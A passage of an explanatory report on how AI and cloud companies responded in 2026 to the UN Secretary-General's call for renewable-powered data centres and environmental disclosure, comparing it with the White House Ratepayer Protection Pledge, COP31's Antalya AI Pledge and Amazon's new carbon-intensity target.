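| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 TWh | 355 MW | 362 million litres |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 TWh | 246 MW | 264 million litres |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 TWh | 164 MW | 420 million litres |
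| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 TWh | 158 MW | 1,292 million litres |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1.31 TWh | 149 MW | 18 million litres |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 TWh | 109 MW | 981 million litres |

A company-wide average would hide the difference in water use between Quincy and Dublin. Quincy withdrew about 70 times as much water as Dublin for a similar amount of electricity, although 74% of Quincy's water was recycled or otherwise not drinkable.

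Outsiders can also use the electricity figures to estimate emissions without guessing how busy the servers are, which was the main uncertainty in the Harvard-led study of American data centres. At that study's average of 0.31 tonnes per MWh, the Boydton site would cause nearly a million tonnes of emissions a year.

The locations in the table add up to about 15.9 TWh, only 43% of Microsoft's electricity use. Offices use some of the rest, but leased data centres, which the table leaves out, probably use most of it. Microsoft doesn't show which contracts serve which location, so a reader can't tell whether renewable purchases match consumption in Boydton or Dublin. Deloitte reviewed the company-wide totals, at a lower level of assurance than a full audit, but not the local figures.

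### The AI start-ups

According to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report by August 2026. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a group of companies that pays for carbon removal. OpenAI pointed to a sustainability committee and its promises to communities near Stargate sites, such as using little water.

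These companies can still rely on fossil fuels through the servers they rent. Anthropic, for example, pays billions of dollars for computing at xAI's gas-powered Colossus data centres. That electricity would appear in Anthropic's accounts only if the company chose to report it.

A California law, SB 253, should force some disclosure. It covers the worldwide emissions of companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. Requirements to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions began taking effect in November 2026. Anthropic said it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to comply, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data centre partners.

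The first reports may contain little of interest, because companies can count rented servers under Scope 3, which the law isn't due to cover until 2027. An AI company could therefore comply by reporting mainly emissions from its offices and leaving out the data centres that train and run its models. A combined figure for all three scopes would be much more useful, but accountants haven't agreed on how to divide a shared data centre's emissions among its customers.

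Stock-market filings are unlikely to supply the missing emissions figures. When xAI's owner, SpaceX, prepared to sell shares in 2026, it revised its prospectus to list water scarcity as a business risk but did not address emissions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November therefore didn't in itself require it to publish emissions figures, and neither would OpenAI's planned listing.

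Investors could still demand the figures. Jonas Kron of Trillium, an investment firm, says about a quarter of shareholders in large technology companies have recently voted for better climate disclosure. That is a smaller proportion than in the early 2020s. Not disclosing emissions also doesn't seem to have hurt SpaceX's share sale.

### The White House pledge on paying for power

Several of the same companies had made a different promise about electricity three months before Guterres spoke. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. President Trump had announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2026). Anthropic did not sign it.

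The pledge is meant to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. The text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

1. Build, bring or buy enough new power supply to meet the companies' new demand, and pay its full cost.
2. Pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need.
3. Negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them, whether or not they use the electricity.
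4. Hire and train local workers.
5. Help grid operators, where possible by making backup generators available during shortages.

The text includes nothing about the source of the power, so a company can meet the first commitment with a wind farm, a reactor or a gas plant. The fifth commitment could slightly increase emissions because most backup generators burn diesel, although they would run for only a few hours a year.

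The White House fact sheet accompanying the pledge, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), is less neutral than the pledge itself. It praises the president for keeping coal plants open, expanding nuclear power and ending subsidies for what it calls "unreliable energy sources". The fact sheet does not bind the signatories, who can still buy solar power.

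The pledge goes further than Guterres did in one respect, because it calls for power from "new or otherwise additive" plants. He didn't say whether renewable purchases had to add to supply.

| | Guterres's call | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Energy source | Renewable | Any |
| New supply | Not specified | Required for new demand |
| Coverage | Every data centre | US data centres |
| Deadline | 2030 | None |
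| Environmental disclosure | Required | None |
| Companies signed up at launch | None named | Seven |

A company could act on both requests by paying for a new wind farm to supply a new American data centre, but building gas turbines would meet only the White House's request.

The pledge is voluntary, as TechInformed notes, and the text includes no penalties or public reporting. A presidential proclamation issued the same day says the companies guaranteed that data centres won't raise household electricity costs (GovInfo). On 23 July the administration extended the pledge to state politicians, developers and electricity suppliers.

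Utilities and states matter because they can turn parts of the pledge into enforceable contracts. If a data centre company agrees to pay for a plant for 15 years, the utility can sue if it doesn't pay. But the pledge gives utilities no similar reason to require renewable energy in those contracts.

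## What companies committed to after the call

No major AI company is known to have publicly answered Guterres's request between 23 June and early December 2026. Neither St. John nor Reuters quoted a company's response in their reports on the day of the speech. Companies may have replied to the UN privately, but a private reply would not provide the public disclosure or the commitment that Guterres had asked for.

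Amazon's Kara Hurst told Axios that there should be a single reporting standard and that every company building data centres should disclose its environmental footprint. She gave the interview before the UN announced its initiative, so her remarks were not a reply to it.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon emphasised efficiency improvements in their summer reports, according to Axios' *UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality* (2026). Such improvements reduce the electricity needed for each task but don't change where it comes from.

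Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that competition and stock-market listings make companies reluctant to share figures. He doesn't expect regulation soon and thinks pressure will come from customers such as consumer brands. That is plausible, because a brand that rents cloud computing has to estimate the resulting emissions for its own accounts.

### Guterres repeats the request in Geneva

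On 6 July 2026 Guterres repeated both parts of his June request to AI companies at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). The UN meeting in Geneva brought together governments, technology companies, academics and campaigners.

This time the participants included technology companies, as well as governments that could have required the disclosure. But disclosure was one of many requests Guterres made in the speech. He also proposed a child safety pledge for AI companies and a global fund for AI in poorer countries, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he described as his greatest concern.

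### What the Antalya AI Pledge says

The nearest thing to a follow-up was a voluntary pledge on AI and the climate. Türkiye's presidency of the COP31 climate summit and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published the text in late October 2026 and launched the pledge at the summit in Antalya on 16 November.

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is open to governments, companies, universities, cities and campaign groups. Its preamble cites earlier climate decisions, a UN Environment Assembly resolution and a UNESCO recommendation, but not Guterres's initiative. Under the preamble, the pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Signatories carry them out in line with national law, including law on "data sharing and disclosure".

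The pledge then lists four actions. It introduces the details of each with "for example by", so a signatory can carry out the action in other ways.

The first action, to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, is the closest to Guterres's renewable energy request. However, it covers "zero- and low-emission energy", which includes nuclear power and, because "low" is undefined, perhaps gas plants with carbon capture. The commitment is to an increasing share of that energy rather than full supply, and it has no deadline.

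A company can increase its share of low-emission energy and still burn more fossil fuel. Suppose it uses 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, half from low-emission sources. If its consumption doubles and the low-emission share rises to 60%, it has done what the pledge suggests, but its electricity from other sources has grown from 5 TWh to 8 TWh.

The same action covers efficient cooling, energy and water efficiency, and connecting data centres to grids in a way that lets low-emission sources meet the new demand. It also mentions "appropriately allocating" the cost of new power lines but doesn't specify who should pay. The American companies that signed the White House pledge in March had already gone further by agreeing to pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need.

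Under the second action, signatories are to apply recognised environmental standards when they design, buy and dispose of AI systems, and to reuse and recycle equipment. One of the standards the pledge cites, a new set of ITU guidelines, could be useful to Guterres, whose initiative had no reporting template. ITU (2026) describes the guidelines as the first international ones for measuring AI's full environmental footprint.

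The pledge's third action is to "support assessment and reporting" of AI's environmental impact. Guterres wanted each company to publish its own carbon, water and land footprints. The examples given in the pledge are international cooperation to build the capacity for such assessments, and "facilitating the sharing" of results where national circumstances and law allow. A company could fund a training course on carbon accounting and claim to have carried out this action without publishing any figures.

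The fourth action is to provide money, computing power and data for AI projects that help developing countries cut emissions or adapt to climate change. Guterres's request to companies included nothing equivalent.

| | Guterres's call | Antalya AI Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Energy source | Renewable | Zero- and low-emission |
| How much | Every data centre | An increasing share |
| Deadline for supply | 2030 | None |
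| Disclosure | Each company's carbon, water and land footprints | Support for assessment and reporting |
| Follow-up | None announced | Yearly reviews of collective progress until 2030 |

### The annexes and the yearly reviews

Signatories can add commitments from an annex. Annex A, for governments, is a checklist with stronger language than the pledge itself. A government can choose to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose their energy use and environmental impact, or to "progressively require" AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. It can also start a national inventory of the energy use and emissions of digital technology, adopt rules for buying efficient equipment, or train people in AI skills.

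The requirement to use low-emission energy could matter more than anything a company signs, because if a government ticked that box and then passed a law, it would apply to every data centre in the country, including those of companies that ignored the pledge. But the annex is voluntary, like the rest, and a government that ticks the box promises only to work towards such a rule, with no date.

The pledge invites signatories to review their progress at each yearly climate summit until 2030, starting with COP32 at the end of 2027. The ITU's Green Digital Action programme will help with the reviews. If the 2030 summit is included, there would be four reviews, the last in the year of Guterres's deadline.

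The reviews cover "collective progress". The text doesn't require any signatory to report its own electricity supply, and it includes no penalty for doing nothing. The ITU nonetheless committed to track progress and hold participants accountable, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). The ITU could publish each signatory's promises beside its actions, but a company that refused to supply the figures would break no rule.

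### Who signed, and who stayed away

The counts from launch day differ because signatures were still arriving. On the morning of 16 November the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, according to Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, in Anadolu's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). It had 90 endorsements at the launch, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The 271 commitments are probably choices from the annexes, between three and four per signatory, so the total is a poor measure of how much anyone has promised to change.

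Only nine of the 90 signatories were countries. South Korea is a significant user of AI, but the other eight were small. The IEA already expected renewables and nuclear power to supply a much larger share of the electricity used by data centres in Japan and South Korea by 2030, so South Korea could probably report an increasing share without any new policy.

Türkiye's plans also fall well short of Guterres's target. Kacır said the country aims to have at least 1 gigawatt (GW) of data centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity coming from low-carbon sources under long-term contracts. If those data centres drew a constant gigawatt, up to 3.5 TWh a year could come from coal and gas.

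Alibaba was the only very large technology company to sign. It already had a target of running its cloud business on "clean" energy by 2030, which is more demanding than the commitment it signed to an increasing share with no date, so signing adds little to its electricity commitments. Signing does expose Alibaba to questions at the yearly reviews, which could be uncomfortable because it is based in China, where data centres run mostly on coal power.

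Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about the pledge, according to bdnews24.com. Amazon declined to comment on it but pointed to a new electricity target and its existing goal of net-zero emissions by 2040. None of the five is known to have explained why it did not sign.

The United States government also stayed away from the summit for the second year in a row, after President Trump withdrew from the UN climate process. American companies could still have signed, because the pledge accepts companies from any country. They may have seen little benefit in joining a UN climate effort that their own government had rejected, particularly when they need federal permits and grid connections. But this is speculation, and a company might equally have objected to the pledge's wording.

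The list may have grown since. The ITU is keeping the pledge open until COP32 and was still inviting endorsements on its *Green Digital Action* page at the start of December. ITU staff say they are talking to the major technology companies.

### What campaigners made of the pledge

Campaigners began criticising the pledge before anyone signed it. In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (World Resources Institute, 2026), the research group's chief AI officer, Evan Tachovsky, welcomed the pledge's direction but said it lacked the mechanisms to steer countries and companies onto a better path. He wanted mandatory disclosure of energy and water use, clean energy for data centres, and a rule that companies pay for their own grid upgrades.

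Tachovsky also objected that the pledge gives local communities no say in decisions about data centres and includes no safeguards for water or air quality. The text does mention water efficiency, but a data centre that uses little water per server can still take too much from a small town's supply. Air pollution, the main complaint of people living near xAI's turbines in Southaven, isn't among the pledge's examples.

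*Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), by the European campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, took the pledge as a sign of how seriously governments now regard the growth of data centres. It also promoted protests on 6 and 7 November that called for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. That demand goes much further than that of Guterres, who accepted that companies would build more data centres and asked them to change the power supply.

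### Amazon's target for carbon intensity

On 17 November, the day after the pledge's launch, Amazon set a goal of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The effect on total emissions depends on how much electricity Amazon uses:

*Emissions in 2030 ÷ emissions in 2019 = 0.35 × (electricity use in 2030 ÷ electricity use in 2019)*

The two effects cancel out when electricity use grows 2.86 times, since 0.35 × 2.86 is about 1. Beyond that point, Amazon could meet its target and still emit more than it did in 2019.

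| Amazon's electricity use in 2030, compared with 2019 | Emissions from electricity if Amazon exactly meets the target |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 30% lower |
| 2.86 times as much | The same |
| Four times as much | 40% higher |
| Six times as much | 110% higher |

Growth of 10% a year produces a 2.86-fold increase over those eleven years. Microsoft's and Google's electricity use grew much faster than that in their latest reporting years.

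Hurst said Amazon chose a per-unit measure because it shows whether the company is cleaning up its electricity "however much we grow", and that a near-term goal keeps the company focused and lets customers follow its progress. Amazon's carbon director, Chris Roe, told Clancy that the company based the 65% on the IEA's pathway to net-zero emissions by 2050 and consulted academics, including experts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

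The IEA's pathway covers the whole world's electricity use, which grows much more slowly than Amazon's. If global use grew by 3% a year from 2019 to 2030, a 65% cut in carbon intensity would roughly halve emissions. A company whose consumption quadruples can make the same cut per megawatt-hour and still emit more than before. Amazon's description of its target as "science-aligned" is therefore generous.

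Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, made the same objection to Clancy. He said the target was for "lower emissions per unit of electricity used, not a reduction in absolute emissions". Day credited Amazon with significant investment in low-carbon technology, but he called its pledges very weak and said it had used its influence to argue for looser accounting rules.

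Amazon's choice of measure has some merit, because Guterres's request on renewables was also about how clean the electricity is and set no limit on how much a company uses. But a data centre that runs entirely on wind and solar power has a carbon intensity of about zero in company accounts, so its reported emissions stay near zero however much it grows. A 65% cut leaves 35% of the original carbon intensity, so emissions still grow with the business.

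Amazon's target also leaves out the word "renewable", which its previous electricity goal included. Nuclear power counts towards the new target, and gas can too if it replaces a dirtier source. Switching from coal power at 0.9 tonnes per MWh to an efficient gas plant at 0.34 cuts carbon intensity by 62%, nearly the whole target. The target is an average for all of Amazon's operations, so it sets no requirement for individual data centres.

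### Had Amazon already met it?

Amazon hasn't published its carbon intensity for 2019 or any later year, so nobody outside the company can measure its progress. A spokesperson told a Bloomberg columnist that the company hadn't released those figures "yet", according to Newsday. Amazon promised to report progress every year, starting with its next sustainability report, likely in mid-2027.

*How Amazon's new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy* (Joshi, 2026) estimates that Amazon had already achieved the 65% cut in 2021. Joshi, a climate analyst and critic of the technology industry, says the estimate rests on assumptions because Amazon withholds so much information.

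The estimate is consistent with Amazon's earlier claims about renewable energy. The company said that renewables covered 42% of its electricity use in 2019 and 85% in 2021. The uncovered share therefore fell from 58% to 15%. If the uncovered electricity was equally carbon-intensive in both years, market-based carbon intensity fell by:

*1 − (15 ÷ 58) ≈ 74%*

Joshi's conclusion holds only if Amazon uses market-based accounting. With location-based accounting, the target would be extremely ambitious, because the grids that supply Amazon would have to become 65% cleaner in eleven years. Microsoft's location-based carbon intensity fell by only about 3% in its latest reporting year. It would be odd for a company to base a public target on grids it doesn't control, so Amazon is much more likely to be using market-based accounting, and Joshi is probably right.

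Joshi suspects that Amazon chose a weak target to leave room for emissions from new gas plants, which it can't cancel out with energy certificates if it owns the plants. The motive is a guess, but a rough calculation suggests that the target does leave room. If the uncovered 58% of Amazon's electricity in 2019 had the world's average carbon intensity of about 0.42 tonnes per MWh, Amazon's overall intensity that year was about 0.24, which puts the target at about 0.085. Its intensity in 2025 was already lower, at about 0.06, based on market-based emissions of around 4 million tonnes and this report's earlier estimate of 67 TWh.

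If Amazon's consumption then doubled to 134 TWh by 2030, the target would allow about 11 million tonnes of emissions a year, nearly three times the 2025 figure. An off-grid gas plant that Amazon is planning in West Texas could emit up to 33 million tonnes a year, according to Newsday. On these assumptions, Amazon would miss the target if it ran the plant at full output and counted all of its emissions.

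The new reporting could have one useful side effect. If Amazon publishes its carbon intensity alongside its emissions from electricity, counted in the same way, anyone can divide one by the other:

*Electricity use = emissions from electricity ÷ carbon intensity*

That would reveal the total that Amazon has so far withheld. Roe told Clancy the company was still working out exactly what it would disclose. If it publishes only a percentage change since 2019, readers won't be able to calculate the total.

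### Other commitments made since June

Since June, no company is known to have described a commitment as a response to Guterres's call. Nor is any known to have promised either of the things he asked for, full disclosure and renewable energy for every data centre by 2030.

| Step taken after 23 June 2026 | How it relates to the call |
|---|---|
| Alibaba signs the Antalya AI Pledge | Responds to a separate UN-backed pledge with weaker terms |
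| Amazon sets its carbon-intensity target | Covers part of the same problem, without requiring renewables or full supply |
| Amazon announces four wind and solar farms in India | Renewable, but in one country |
| Meta contracts for a 144 MW solar farm in Texas | Renewable, but one project |
| Amazon and Google sign contracts with Constellation | Mainly nuclear power |
| OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to report emissions | Responds to a California law |

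The Indian projects come closest to the kind of supply Guterres wanted. They are part of a $4 billion programme of power purchase agreements that will add about 2 GW to India's grid, and Amazon plans to invest another $7 billion in renewable energy there by 2030, according to Clancy. If the 2 GW averages a quarter of its maximum output, it will generate about 4.4 TWh a year, around 7% of Amazon's estimated consumption in 2025.

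Amazon was buying wind and solar power long before June 2026, and lately it has bought less. In the first nine months of 2026 it contracted for 1.6 GW of clean power, about half of it nuclear, compared with 7.6 GW for Meta and 3.7 GW for Google, according to BloombergNEF figures in Newsday. Companies negotiate these contracts for many months, so talks on the deals they signed in the summer and autumn probably began before Guterres spoke.

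Joshi expects more climate targets like Amazon's in 2027, as technology companies respond to the backlash against data centres and prepare for a possible change of government in Washington. He notes that companies have rarely dropped their older targets formally, even when their emissions are rising. Meta may become an exception, since it was reconsidering its 2030 climate goal the week Amazon announced its new one.
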